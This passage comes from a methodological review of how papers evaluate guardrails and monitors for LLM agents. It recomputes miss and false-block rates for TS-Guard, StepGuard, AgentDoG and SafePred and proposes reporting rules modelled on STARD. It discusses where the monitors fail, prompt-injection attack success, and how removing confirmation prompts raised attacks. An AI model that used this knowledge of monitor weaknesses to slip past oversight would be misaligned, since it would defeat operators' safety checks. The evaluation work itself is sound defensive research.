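| NEXUS | Labeled plans | Several, all with the same error rates | Fixed rules, in effect |
| Guardrails as Infrastructure | Replayed tool calls | 5, with 3 distinct results | Hand-written rules |
| DreamGuard | Live tasks; labeled runs | 1 live | Separate safe runs |
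| SAFETY SENTRY | Labeled steps | 3 named, from a sweep | Test data, then a check on validation data |
| OSGuard | Live tasks; labeled actions | 1 | The model's verdict |
| HarnessSecurity-Bench | Live tasks | On and off | The products' own switches |

All twelve papers have at least one test that measures safety and usefulness on the same configuration. Seven measure whole tasks, and all seven also test the agent without the guardrail. The other five count errors on recorded or labeled cases.

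The papers' reporting is weakest in the number of settings it covers. Only four papers show their own guardrail at two or more settings with different error rates: those on TS-Guard, STEPSAFE, Guardrails as Infrastructure and SAFETY SENTRY. The papers on DreamGuard and SAFETY SENTRY set a threshold to meet a stated error rate.

The remaining questions concern rival guardrails, uncertainty, base rates and attackers who adapt. The second table covers them for four papers that each compare a new guardrail with existing ones.

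| Paper on | Rival guardrails | Repeats or intervals | Unsafe share of labeled cases | Adaptive attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard | Original prompts, no tuning | None given | 29% to 72% in strict mode | Not tested |
| AgentDoG | One verdict each | None given | 50% on its main test | Not tested |
| StepGuard | One setting each | Three repeats of one trained model | 29% and 50% on labeled steps | Named as untested |
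| SafePred | Default or original configuration | None given | Not stated | Not tested |

None of the four papers calculates precision or cost at a lower base rate, whereas Felicia and colleagues do so for StepShield. Chen, Liao and colleagues take one useful precaution by running SafePred and its closest rival, HarmonyGuard, on the same underlying model.

As in the DreamGuard test, the spread across repeated runs on the same cases doesn't include sampling error. Zheng and colleagues scored the same trained StepGuard three times and got standard deviations below 0.6 points on labeled steps. They note that this doesn't measure variation between separately trained models. *EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), a paper on guardrails for robots, similarly reports a spread for every accuracy figure. One baseline model scores 47.3% ± 0.6 on 329 scenes, where sampling error alone would be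 about 5 points either way.

### TS-Guard in strict and loose mode

TS-Guard reads the user's request, the earlier steps and the proposed tool call. It writes a short analysis and then answers three questions: whether the request is harmful, whether the call is connected to an injected instruction, and whether the call is safe, controversial or unsafe. In training, each wrong answer lowers the reward by a third of the maximum.

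Mou and colleagues score guardrails on TS-Bench, their set of labeled steps, in two modes. Strict mode counts "controversial" as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. On two of the three test sets, the mode also changes the correct labels, because the annotators labeled some steps controversial too. The steps from AgentDojo have no controversial labels, so switching modes there changes only how strict the guardrail is, much like moving a threshold.

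The paper gives accuracy, F1 and recall, and the false-block rate follows from those. The AgentDojo set has 868 safe and 352 unsafe steps. In strict mode, TS-Guard caught 89.49% of the unsafe ones, or 315, and was right on 91.72% of all 1,220 steps, or 1,119. It therefore allowed 1,119 − 315 = 804 safe steps and blocked the other 64:

$$\text{false-block rate} = \frac{868 - 804}{868} \approx 7.4\%.$$

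The same calculation works for the general-purpose models in the comparison:

| | Strict: detection, false blocks | Strict: F1 | Loose: detection, false blocks | Loose: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard | 89.5%, 7.4% | 86.2 | 52.8%, 0.8% | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.3%, 25.5% | 72.3 | 84.9%, 14.3% | 77.1 |
| GPT-4o | 100%, 62.2% | 56.6 | 99.1%, 20.9% | 79.1 |

TS-Guard scores 30 points above GPT-4o in strict mode but 11 points below it in loose mode, and the order of all three models reverses. *ToolSafe* reports the strict results in its main text, where it states that TS-Guard consistently outperforms all baselines. It reports the loose results in an appendix, where it acknowledges that TS-Guard comes third on this set.

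When each model runs in its better mode, TS-Guard still leads GPT-4o, 86.2 to 79.1. In those modes, TS-Guard missed 37 unsafe steps and blocked 64 safe ones, while GPT-4o missed 3 and blocked 181. If 1% of steps were unsafe, GPT-4o would be the better choice only if a miss were at least 138 times as bad as a false block. TS-Guard is therefore still the better choice for ordinary work, but most of the 30-point lead comes from running GPT-4o in a mode that suits it badly.

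The steps from AgentHarm pose a different problem because 72% of them are unsafe in strict mode, so flagging every step would give an F1 of 83.6. GPT-4o scored 84.8 and ShieldAgent 82.6, neither much better than that baseline. TS-Guard scored 90.2 but blocked 46% of the safe steps. Llama Guard 3 scored about 86, catching 81% of unsafe steps and blocking only 18% of safe ones. Youden's J would rank Llama Guard 3 above TS-Guard, 63 to 51.

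TS-Guard's strongest result is on steps from Agent Security Bench, where it scored an F1 of 94.8 and the next best model scored 63.0. Of TS-Guard's 2,193 training steps, 1,520 came from other domains of the same benchmark. Mou and colleagues found almost no near-duplicates between the training and test sets, but the other models had no comparable training on that benchmark's style of attack.

### The same guardrail with two responses to a block

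The live tests in *ToolSafe* show how much task completion depends on what happens after the guardrail raises an alarm. With GPT-4o as the agent on AgentDojo, Mou and colleagues tested TS-Guard in LlamaFirewall, which ends the run, and in their own TS-Flow, which passes TS-Guard's analysis to the agent and lets it continue.

| | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 56.2% | 26.9% |
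| TS-Guard in LlamaFirewall, run ends | 0.95% | 20.8% |
| TS-Guard in TS-Flow, agent continues | 1.2% | 42.8% |

The two guarded versions have nearly the same attack success rate, but TS-Flow completes twice as many tasks. The LlamaFirewall version also has an input filter, so the difference in how they respond to a block may not explain the whole gap in task completion. The content of the feedback also affects attack success. On indirect injections in Agent Security Bench, attacks on a Qwen agent succeeded 7.0% of the time when the agent saw the full analysis and 26.0% when it saw only the safety rating.

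The completion gain applies to tasks under attack, where a guardrail can stop an injection from keeping the agent from finishing. It doesn't measure TS-Guard's effect on ordinary tasks. On AgentHarm, Mou and colleagues tested only harmful requests, and refusals rose from 62.5% to 94.3%. Zheng and colleagues later ran TS-Guard with a different agent and also included AgentHarm's benign tasks, where completion fell from 70.9% to 58.4%.

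### StepGuard's fuller account

Of the four papers in the second table, Zheng and colleagues' paper on StepGuard gives readers the most information for judging its results. It includes a row with no defense, changes only the guardrail between rows, and reports accuracy separately for safe and unsafe actions. It also lists what it didn't test, including adaptive adversaries.

| | AgentDojo: attack success, utility | AgentDyn: attack success, utility | AgentHarm: malicious score, completion |
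|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 25.1%, 89.7% | 21.2%, 73.3% | 22.8, 70.9% |
| TS-Guard | 6.2%, 92.8% | 13.8%, 70.0% | 5.4, 58.4% |
| ShieldAgent | 18.1%, 85.3% | 20.0%, 70.0% | 1.3, 18.7% |
| StepGuard | 1.2%, 90.7% | 9.3%, 66.7% | 3.4, 52.8% |

These rows make it possible to check the abstract, which gives a 77.3% cut in attack success for a loss of 2.8 points of utility. Both are averages over AgentDojo and AgentDyn. Adding AgentHarm's completion rate gives

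$$\frac{89.7+73.3+70.9}{3} - \frac{90.7+66.7+52.8}{3} \approx 7.9 \text{ points},$$

nearly three times the loss in the abstract. Zheng and colleagues describe the AgentHarm result in the main text and say that no guardrail achieved a clearly favorable trade-off there. There is some reason to keep it apart, since AgentHarm's scores measure different things. But a reader who stops at the abstract will underestimate the cost.

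A second claim concerns Balance-GRPO, Zheng and colleagues' variant of the standard training method, GRPO. GRPO has the model answer the same question several times and rewards the better answers. Balance-GRPO also gives more weight to whichever kind of action, safe or unsafe, the model currently judges less accurately. The last column below estimates how far apart the safe and unsafe scores would be under the bell-curve model from the example of guardrails A and B.

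| Training | Safe actions allowed | Unsafe actions caught | Implied separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 69.3% | 91.1% | 1.85 |
| GRPO | 75.3% | 88.3% | 1.87 |
| GRPO with fixed weights | 85.4% | 77.5% | 1.81 |
| Balance-GRPO | 78.4% | 86.4% | 1.88 |

The separations are almost the same, so on these tests the training methods mostly moved the guardrail along the same safety-utility trade-off curve. That can still be useful. In live runs, agents guarded by Balance-GRPO completed 5.4 points more tasks than those guarded by GRPO on AgentDojo and 6.7 more on AgentDyn, with attack success only 0.3 points higher on each. Setting a threshold on the plain GRPO model's verdict probability might have achieved the same with less effort, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

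There is some evidence that Balance-GRPO brings a real improvement in judgment. On 100 runs that people checked by hand, it got 38 of 50 safe runs right, up from 34, and 44 of 50 unsafe runs, up from 41. That total gain of seven runs is too small to settle whether judgment really improved.

*ToolSafe* and the later StepGuard paper by Zheng and colleagues both tested TS-Guard on the same 1,220 AgentDojo steps. Both reported 91.7% accuracy, but F1 was 86.2 in *ToolSafe* and 83.5 in the StepGuard paper. Both pairs of figures imply about 101 errors, but *ToolSafe* had 37 misses and 64 false blocks, while the later test had about 96 misses and 5 false blocks. The two teams had apparently run the same guardrail at different levels of strictness, a difference that can't be seen from accuracy alone.

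On the same steps, StepGuard's accuracy of 95.7% and F1 of 93.0 imply that it caught about 99% of unsafe steps and blocked about 6% of safe ones. Both rates are better than TS-Guard's in its strict setting. Together, the two papers therefore show what neither shows alone, that StepGuard's lead on this test comes from distinguishing safe steps from unsafe ones more accurately and not just from a favorable threshold.

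### AgentDoG at a lower base rate

*AgentDoG* reports precision, recall, accuracy and F1, which together determine both error rates. On ATBench, with 250 safe and 250 unsafe runs, the version based on Qwen3-4B caught 95.6% of unsafe runs with 90.5% precision. That means 239 correct alarms and 25 false ones, for a false-block rate of 10%.

One of the baselines, the much larger general-purpose model Qwen3-235B, caught only 69.6% of unsafe runs but raised just one false alarm. AgentDoG has the higher F1, 93.0 to 81.9. If 2% of runs were unsafe, precision would fall to about 16% for AgentDoG and about 78% for Qwen3-235B. AgentDoG would then be the better choice only if a miss were at least 18 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio is plausible for an agent with access to production systems but doubtful for an assistant that drafts calendar entries. Qwen3-235B's false-alarm rate is uncertain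 because it is based on a single false alarm, and it could be as high as 2%.

Three of the four models that voted on the labels, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and QwQ, are also baselines in the test. All four agreed on 273 of the 500 runs, and people spot-checked a fifth of those. Reviewers examined every run on which the models disagreed. If using these models as voters distorted the comparison, it probably helped the baselines rather than AgentDoG.

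Results labeled "ATBench" also aren't all comparable. AgentDoG's accuracy is 92.8% in its own paper but 61.9% in Zheng and colleagues' paper, which used a larger version with 1,000 runs. The guardrail itself probably didn't cause the difference, since its accuracy on another benchmark, R-Judge, was similar in both papers (91.8% and 88.7%). GPT models also scored lower on the larger ATBench, where GPT-5.4 reached 65.9%, than on the smaller one, where the earlier GPT-5.2 reached 90.0%. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), AgentDoG's successor, still judges whole runs but adds tests across different environments.

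Guardrails generally look worse in papers that propose a competitor. The comparison in *STEPSAFE* included three of the guardrails above:

| | Misses, own paper | False blocks, own paper | Misses, *STEPSAFE* | False blocks, *STEPSAFE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG, on ATBench | 4.4% | 10% | 8.2% | 58.7% |
| TS-Guard, on AgentDojo steps in strict mode | 10.5% | 7.4% | 39.4% | 24.2% |
| StepGuard, average over its labeled tests | 13.6% | 21.6% | 32.7% | 21.5% |

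Five of the six error rates are higher in the rival's test, and the sixth is unchanged. Some of the difference comes from how errors are defined, since *STEPSAFE* scores unfinished runs and requires a timely alarm. New kinds of cases probably explain much of the rest, and untuned baselines may contribute.

### SafePred's long-term tasks

SafePred uses a language model to predict an action's immediate effect on the screen and its longer-term effect on the task, and to name any safety policies the action would violate. If the resulting risk score exceeds a threshold, the agent gets an explanation and revises its plan. SafePred mainly argues that ordinary guardrails overlook delayed harms, such as other software breaking after an agent upgrades the system's Python version.

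With SafePred, the share of 100 tasks without a policy violation on OS-Harm, a benchmark for computer-use agents, rose from 87% to 99%, and the share completed rose from 22% to 35%. On WASP, a prompt-injection test with 84 cases, compliance rose from 54.8% to 97.6% and completion from 63.1% to 97.6%. These gains are large, especially on WASP, and there is no sign that SafePred improves safety by keeping agents from completing tasks.

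The evidence on long-term risk is much thinner than it looks. The paper's table gives SafePred a completion rate of 35.0% on long-term tasks, compared with 22.7% for the unguarded agent. But the appendix lists 44 long-term tasks, and no whole number of tasks out of 44 gives 35.0%. The figure appears to be the overall result for all 100 tasks, printed in the wrong place. On the other 56 tasks, the completion rate was 42.9%, or 24 tasks. Since SafePred completed 35 tasks in total,

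$$35 - 24 = 11, \qquad \frac{11}{44} = 25.0\%.$$

The unguarded agent completed 10 of the 44 tasks, so the gain is one task. For every other guardrail in the table, the short-term and long-term counts add up to the overall total, which supports this reading. The same figures recur in a test that removes parts of SafePred. The version without long-term prediction also completed 10 tasks (22.7%), so the apparent benefit of long-term prediction shrinks from 12 points to one task.

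SafePred still does much better than HarmonyGuard, which completed 3 of the 44 tasks. SafePred also avoided violations on all 44, but the unguarded agent avoided them on 41, so it is hard to judge from these tasks whether predicting distant consequences makes agents safer. Chen and colleagues say that existing benchmarks represent delayed harm poorly.

Another table in the paper compares guardrails on single steps by accuracy and false-positive rate but leaves out the detection rate. SafePred has an accuracy of 90.6% and a false-positive rate of 4.5%. Readers cannot calculate its detection rate from these figures without knowing the share of unsafe steps in the test. SafePred would have caught about 71% of unsafe steps if they made up a fifth of the test, and about 86% if they made up half.

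The smaller SafePred-8B was trained on larger models' responses on OS-Harm, the same benchmark used to measure its 94% compliance. Its compliance may be lower on new tasks.

A later paper, *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), varied how much a guardrail's predictions influence the agent. More influence didn't steadily improve safety, and the benefit differed between models and environments. The predictions could also lower task completion, and they made runs much more expensive. SafePred reported only one level of influence and one threshold, so its readers couldn't have anticipated these results.

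### Rules and security switches

Researchers who use fixed rules have fewer settings to report, but their results depend heavily on the policy. In *Symbolic Guardrails for Domain-Specific Agents*, Hong, She and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security and found that 85% had no concrete policy. Some gave agents only a general goal, such as maintaining discretion. A concrete rule would bar an airline agent from helping once the customer has flown any part of the trip.

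When a policy is vague, a guardrail's miss rate depends on who wrote the labels, as it did with Turan's simulated reviewers. Where benchmarks for specialized agents stated clear policies, Hong and colleagues judged that fixed checks could enforce 74% of the requirements, mostly with simple methods such as validating a tool's inputs.

One paper tested six types of check on three benchmarks and concluded that the checks improved safety without sacrificing utility. Unlike a classifier, a correct check is guaranteed to catch every violation of the rule it enforces, but not violations of other requirements. If violations were spread evenly over all the stated requirements, checks covering 74% of those requirements would miss about a quarter of the violations. The result on utility also doesn't apply to rules in general. LEANGUARD enforces its policy with fixed logic too, but it stopped much legitimate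 work where it ran read-only.

Zhu and colleagues test such restrictions more broadly, using their benchmark of 23 coding tasks with misleading or malicious material planted in the task environment. As in AgentDojo, separate programs check whether the agent completed the legitimate work and whether the attack succeeded.

| Setting switched on | Attack success before and after | Change in utility |
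|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | 57.1%, 0.8% | −24.5 points |
| Read-only mode | 8.3%, 0.8% | −34.0 points |

Network isolation and read-only mode would look identical if only attack success were reported, since both have a rate of 0.8%. With the baselines and utility included, network isolation loses less than half a point of utility for each point of attack success it removes, while read-only mode loses about 4.5. Blocking a list of dangerous commands reduced attack success and slightly raised utility. Turning on automatic approval, which removes confirmation prompts, also raised utility, but attack success rose from 29.2% to 95.6%. Comparing results with each setting on and off is enough to show which restrictions greatly reduce utility for the protection they provide.

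### Why papers stop at one setting

Live runs take a lot of time and compute. Zhu and colleagues' 2,500 trials took 589 hours of agent time and more than 2.2 billion tokens, or about 14 minutes and 900,000 tokens per trial. Testing ten settings instead of two, with the same number of trials per setting, would take nearly 3,000 hours. A research group with a limited budget may reasonably choose to test more tasks or more rival guardrails instead of more thresholds.

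Tests on stored text take far fewer resources, so their results can be reported in more detail. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared models that moderate content, not agents' actions, on seven sets of about 200 items each. It reports how often each model flagged harmless items and missed harmful ones, with confidence intervals from 2,000 resamples and every individual decision. One model flagged 85% of harmless items, while another missed 54% of harmful ones. Equivalent data already exist for the labeled steps and runs in the guardrail papers, so limited resources can't explain why several of those papers omit false-block rates for them.

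Closed systems are harder to evaluate. The developers of one ShieldAgent system had not released its code, so Mou and colleagues left its accuracy blank and estimated only its delay. When a commercial model doesn't expose its probabilities, a researcher can still vary the prompt, but the developers of a competing guardrail may object to any prompt except their own. Using the default prompt is easier to defend, even when it is a poor setting for that guardrail.

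Space and convention probably matter too. Conference papers have page limits, and a table with one row per method and one bold number per column fits easily. *ToolSafe* puts its loose-mode results in an appendix. The StepGuard paper plots its live results in the main text and puts the full table in an appendix. Readers need these appendices to check each paper's headline result.

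## What should a fair comparison of guardrails contain?

Researchers who evaluate medical tests faced favorable cutoffs and missing error counts long before agent guardrails existed. In 2003, a group of researchers and journal editors published the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD), a checklist for studies that compare a test's results with patients' true conditions. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) expanded the checklist to 30 items. Researchers who follow it should define the cutoff for a positive result, give reasons for it, and say whether they fixed it in advance or found it by exploring the data. They should also include a confusion matrix, which is a table of the test's results against the true conditions. Guardrail papers often omit both the explanation of the cutoff and the confusion matrix.

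### What STARD changed

The item on cutoffs is included because researchers often choose them using the test data. *Determining the elastography strain ratio cut off value*, a review of an ultrasound measure for breast lumps, found that 62 of 65 studies took their cutoff from an ROC curve using Youden's index. Only one used a cutoff the manufacturer had set beforehand.

The checklist improved reporting, but not by much. Bossuyt and colleagues cite evaluations of the 2003 version that found an average gain of 1.4 items per study. Two later evaluations each compared a journal's 2015 studies with its 2019 studies, scoring them on 29 items. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* (Stahl, Tietz and colleagues, 2022) examined *European Radiology*, which started to encourage authors to use STARD in 2017. *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory* (Stahl,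 Tietz and colleagues, 2023) examined *Radiology*, which made reporting checklists mandatory in 2016.

| | STARD encouraged: 2015, 2019 | STARD mandatory: 2015, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Items reported, of 29 | 15.1, 16.3 (mean) | 18.0, 19.5 (median) |
| Studies that explained the cutoff | 45%, 49% | 59%, 70% |
| Studies with a table of results against true conditions | 10%, 19% | 5%, 11% |
| Studies with a diagram of patient flow | 21%, 50% | 38%, 96% |

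Neither evaluation had a comparison journal, so some of the gain may have come from a general improvement in reporting. Even under the mandatory policy, only 3 of 27 studies included the table of results, which can contain as few as four numbers.

*A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested a checklist for animal research, with less encouraging results. The journal *PLOS ONE* asked authors to complete it for about half of 1,689 manuscripts. No paper in either group complied fully, and only one of 38 sub-items improved, the description of how the animals were kept. Nobody at the journal compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts.

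A guardrail checklist would probably do little if journals and buyers merely asked for it. It would be more likely to work if it were short and readers could check the reported data by computer. The newer version of STARD for artificial intelligence is longer than the original, with 18 new or modified items (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*). *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* lists the added length as a possible barrier to using STARD-AI.

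### The procedure

The following steps are in the order in which a researcher would carry them out.

1. State the policy and the unit of judgment. The policy should be specific enough for two people to label most cases the same way. The unit, such as an action or a run, should be the same for every guardrail.

2. Before testing, fix the false-block budgets, the range of prices for a miss, and the base rate. A budget is the highest false-block rate the operator will accept. A dated public file is enough to show that the researcher didn't choose these after seeing the results.

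3. Calibrate every guardrail, including the baselines, on the same safe cases, and keep those cases out of the test. If a baseline is a language model with a prompt, it should get as many attempts at a good prompt as the new method gets.

4. Report the whole curve, or every available setting if the guardrail has no score. Thresholds for the main comparison must come from step 3. A researcher can also read two test curves at the same false-block rate, but *Readout and Operating-Point Sensitivity in Event-Stream Candidate Selection* (2026) points out that this is a look back at the test data and doesn't give a threshold anyone could have deployed.

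5. Mark the deployed point, which is the setting that users get by default. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* prints results at the default and calibrated thresholds in one table, so readers can see what each setting catches and what it costs.

6. Add the same agent without a guardrail, and the two trivial policies of allowing everything and blocking everything. For unsafe runs, it helps to report how often the guardrail failed to step in and also how often harm followed. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* reports both.

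7. Give counts and confidence intervals, and calculate the intervals from independent groups of cases.

8. Release a file with one row per case, containing the label, the task it came from, and each guardrail's score and verdict.

*Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) has a general checklist with much of the same content. The checklist includes the threshold, the rule used to choose it, the data behind that choice, any cost ratio, and either a confusion matrix or a file of predictions. Such a file would have helped the reviewers in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*, who often couldn't reconstruct a confusion matrix from the figures in published studies.

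Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, applied a similar procedure to monitors that read an agent's internal activations. Gao fixed the thresholds first, then ran each of two new tests once and reported the failures. On AgentDojo, one monitor had an AUC of 0.92 but caught none of 38 unsafe cases at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. Thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced rates between 18.7% and 20% on the test cases.

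The exact form of the rule of three requires at least 59 independent safe cases to set a threshold for a 5% false-alarm budget. On ST-WebAgentBench, Gao had only 23 and left the result blank. A threshold above every possible score would have flagged nothing, and the resulting false-alarm rate of zero would have looked like a success.

### When a guardrail may be called better

A researcher can claim that one guardrail is better than another, without weighing missed unsafe cases against false blocks, if it meets two conditions at every false-block limit fixed in advance. It must miss fewer unsafe cases, by more than chance would explain, and its measured false-block rate must be no higher than the other guardrail's. Both guardrails must face the same cases. Medical reviewers apply a similar standard with QUADAS-C, a tool for judging bias in comparisons of tests. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence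 Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* explains that reviewers use it to check whether the tests were paired on the same patients or randomly assigned, and that it isn't intended for indirect comparisons. A table that takes each guardrail's figures from a different paper would fail this standard.

If neither guardrail dominates the other, a claim that one is better should state the range of relative weights on safety and utility over which it holds. The claim holds if, at every weight in that range, the guardrail has a lower detection cost than its rival and both trivial policies. The comparison should use each guardrail's reported setting with the lowest detection cost at that weight.

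This second rule also has a medical precedent. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) recommends a test if it has the highest benefit across a range of reasonable preferences about missed disease and unnecessary treatment. *LeakBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that build clinical models, requires a model to beat both trivial policies at every threshold checked between 2% and 10%. That range implies that a miss is between 9 and 49 times as bad as a false alarm. The paper describes the range as a design choice and reports that other low ranges would have changed fewer than two of 22 verdicts.

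Vickers and colleagues would object to requiring that the difference be larger than chance. In their example, someone hurrying home can take either of two buses, with average journeys of 30 and 35 minutes, and should take the faster one even if the difference isn't statistically significant. This is good advice for a buyer who has to choose today and pays the same for either guardrail. But a researcher considering whether to publish a claim of superiority can instead say that the test was too small to decide.

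### Two guardrails, from scores to a conclusion

Suppose a researcher compares two invented guardrails, Heron and Wren, for a company's coding agent. Each run counts as one unit, and is unsafe if the agent changes or exposes anything beyond what the user asked for. Before testing, the researcher sets false-block limits of 1% and 5%, assumes that 1% of runs are unsafe, and decides that a miss is as bad as 10 to 200 false blocks. If a false block wastes two minutes, that range covers misses that take between 20 minutes and nearly seven hours to repair.

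The raw data are recordings of the agent working without a guardrail. Each guardrail scores every action, and the file contains the highest score from each run. For unsafe runs, that score excludes actions after the last point at which stopping the agent would have prevented the harm.

To calibrate, the researcher sorts each guardrail's scores on 2,000 separate safe runs, then sets the threshold just above the 20th highest score for the 1% budget and just above the 100th for the 5% budget. These scores are 0.81 and 0.52 for Heron, and 0.97 and 0.74 for Wren. A shared threshold of 0.80 would have put Heron close to its 1% setting and Wren closer to its 5% setting.

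The researcher then applies the four thresholds to 3,000 new safe runs and 600 unsafe ones. The losses below are for 10,000 runs, 100 of them unsafe, with one false block counted as 1. The ranges in parentheses are 95% intervals for the rates.

| | Safe runs blocked, of 3,000 | Unsafe runs missed, of 600 | Cost if a miss = 10 | Cost if a miss = 50 | Cost if a miss = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
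| Heron, 1% budget | 27 (0.6–1.3%) | 180 (26–34%) | 389 | 1,589 | 6,089 |
| Wren, 1% budget | 33 (0.8–1.5%) | 270 (41–49%) | 559 | 2,359 | 9,109 |
| Heron, 5% budget | 159 (4.6–6.2%) | 156 (23–30%) | 785 | 1,825 | 5,725 |
| Wren, 5% budget | 141 (4.0–5.5%) | 120 (17–23%) | 665 | 1,465 | 4,465 |
| No guardrail | 0 | 600 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Block everything | 3,000 | 0 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9,900 |

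For example, Heron at the 1% budget misses 30 of the 100 unsafe runs and blocks about 89 (0.9%) of the 9,900 safe ones. If a miss counts as much as 10 blocked safe runs, the weighted error total is 30 × 10 + 89 = 389.

Heron has fewer errors of both kinds at the 1% budget, and Wren has fewer of both kinds at the 5% budget. Neither therefore dominates, and the claim has to depend on the price. Within the chosen range, the choice comes down to Heron at 1% or Wren at 5%. With $f$ for the false-block rate, $m$ for the miss rate and $b$ for the base rate, their costs are equal when a miss is as bad as

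$$k^* = \frac{(1-b)\,(f_{\text{Wren}} - f_{\text{Heron}})}{b\,(m_{\text{Heron}} - m_{\text{Wren}})} = \frac{0.99 \times (0.047 - 0.009)}{0.01 \times (0.30 - 0.20)} \approx 38$$

false blocks. Heron is cheaper below that price and Wren is cheaper above it.

The case-by-case file shows how uncertain the 38 is as an estimate of the price at which the two guardrails' costs are equal. At these two settings, Wren caught 102 unsafe runs that Heron missed, and Heron caught 42 that Wren missed. Wren also blocked 126 safe runs that Heron allowed, and Heron blocked 12 that Wren allowed. These counts give a 95% interval of about 25 to 63 for the price. A reader who had only the totals in the table, and treated the two guardrails' results as unrelated, would get a wider interval of about 24 to 75.

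The researcher can therefore claim that, when 1% of runs are unsafe, Heron is better if a miss is as bad as 10 to 25 false blocks, and Wren is better if a miss is as bad as 63 to 200. Between 25 and 63, the test is too small to tell which is better. If only 0.1% of runs are unsafe, the two guardrails do equally well when a miss is as bad as about 380 false blocks, so Heron beats Wren over the whole range from 10 to 200. But at that rate, having no guardrail is best if a miss is as bad as fewer than about 13 false blocks.

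Finally, the researcher runs the agent live at the two settings that matter, on 300 ordinary tasks and 300 with planted hazards:

| | Ordinary tasks completed | Hazardous tasks that ended in harm |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 240 | 90 |
| Heron, 1% budget | 238 | 28 |
| Wren, 5% budget | 233 | 19 |

Without a guardrail, the agent caused harm in 90 hazardous tasks. Miss rates of 30% and 20% would therefore give about 27 and 18 harms, which is close to the live results. The difference of five completed tasks between Heron and Wren could easily be due to chance.

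### A minimum version

A company that sells a closed product may be unwilling to publish a full curve, and a guardrail made of fixed rules may not have one. In both cases a useful report can still fit in a paragraph. It would give:

- the policy, the unit, and the version and date of the product;
- the setting, and how the developer chose it;
- the four counts of the confusion matrix, from the version that customers get, with any actions that skip the guardrail counted separately;
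- the results for the same agent without the guardrail;
- the lowest price of a miss at which the guardrail is better than having none, at a stated base rate.

Someone comparing two such products can still use the formula for $k^*$, because it needs only one setting from each. In the invented example, a reader given only Heron's 1% setting and Wren's 5% setting would have calculated the same answer of 38. Those two settings would not have shown that Heron is also better when both have a 1% budget, which matters to a buyer who can't accept more false blocks than that.

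If only one of the two guardrails is adjustable, a researcher can use the calibration data to match its false-block rate to that of the fixed one. Otherwise, the minimum version supports only a claim about the products at their reported settings, and either developer can respond to that claim by publishing results for another setting.

### Objections

Live runs take so much agent time that a small research group can't repeat them at every threshold. Most of the procedure therefore uses recorded runs, which a program can rescore at any number of thresholds. The invented comparison needs 1,800 live trials, 600 for each of three configurations. At the 14 minutes per trial that Zhu and colleagues needed, that is 420 hours of agent time, less than the 589 they spent. This is still partly a problem for guardrails that let the agent continue after a block, because measuring their completion rates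 at other settings requires more live trials.

The concern that a published curve might help attackers is a weak reason to withhold it. The curve shows only how many unsafe actions get through, and an attacker who wants to know which ones can open an account and try some. Scores for individual unsafe cases are more dangerous, because they could show which wording makes the same command look safer. That is a good reason to keep the text of unsafe cases private, but a developer can still publish the scores under case numbers and let an outside auditor see the cases. Gao's materials let a reader recalculate the published metrics from stored scores, and Gao released no new attack text.

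Many buyers want one number, and a table with six rows and three weights for a miss won't fit in a product comparison. A report can give them NIST's normalized cost if it also states the base rate of unsafe runs and how many false blocks a miss counts as. If 1% of runs were unsafe and a miss were as bad as 50 false blocks, Heron's normalized cost would be 0.32 and Wren's 0.29, where lower is better. If a miss were as bad as 10 false blocks, the numbers would be 0.39 and 0.56, with each guardrail at the setting that gives it the lower normalized cost. The ranking reverses, so a buyer still needs to know roughly how bad a miss is compared with a false block.

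The hardest objection to answer is that developers can follow every step and still choose favorable test cases. Tehabsim and colleagues found two examples of how much the choice of test cases can matter in MTK, the detector of jailbreak prompts. One of its twelve attack collections had hundreds of prompts that made the same request with different text added at the end. The random seed in the published code also determined which attack prompts and reference examples the evaluation used. When they compared the published seed with about 50 others, it gave the highest average AUC on three language models and the second highest on the fourth. They draw no conclusion about why the developers chose it.

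Publishing the seed and the scores makes this kind of problem easier to find. Other researchers can then reweight the cases or remove duplicates, but they can't add kinds of attack that the developer left out. EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles* states more generally that a reporting guideline can't establish whether a study was well designed, and it refers readers to separate tools for that.

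The best remedy is for someone other than the developer to supply the test cases. In its 2018 evaluation, NIST sent every team the same test recordings, which the teams agreed not to listen to. Each team had to return a score for every trial and name one system in advance as its main entry. NIST calculated the results, and the rules barred teams from advertising their rank. An independent body could run a similar evaluation for guardrails, although it would have to replace the cases regularly as developers learned what they contained. A large buyer can also test competing guardrails on a few thousand of its own recorded runs, which no developer has seen.
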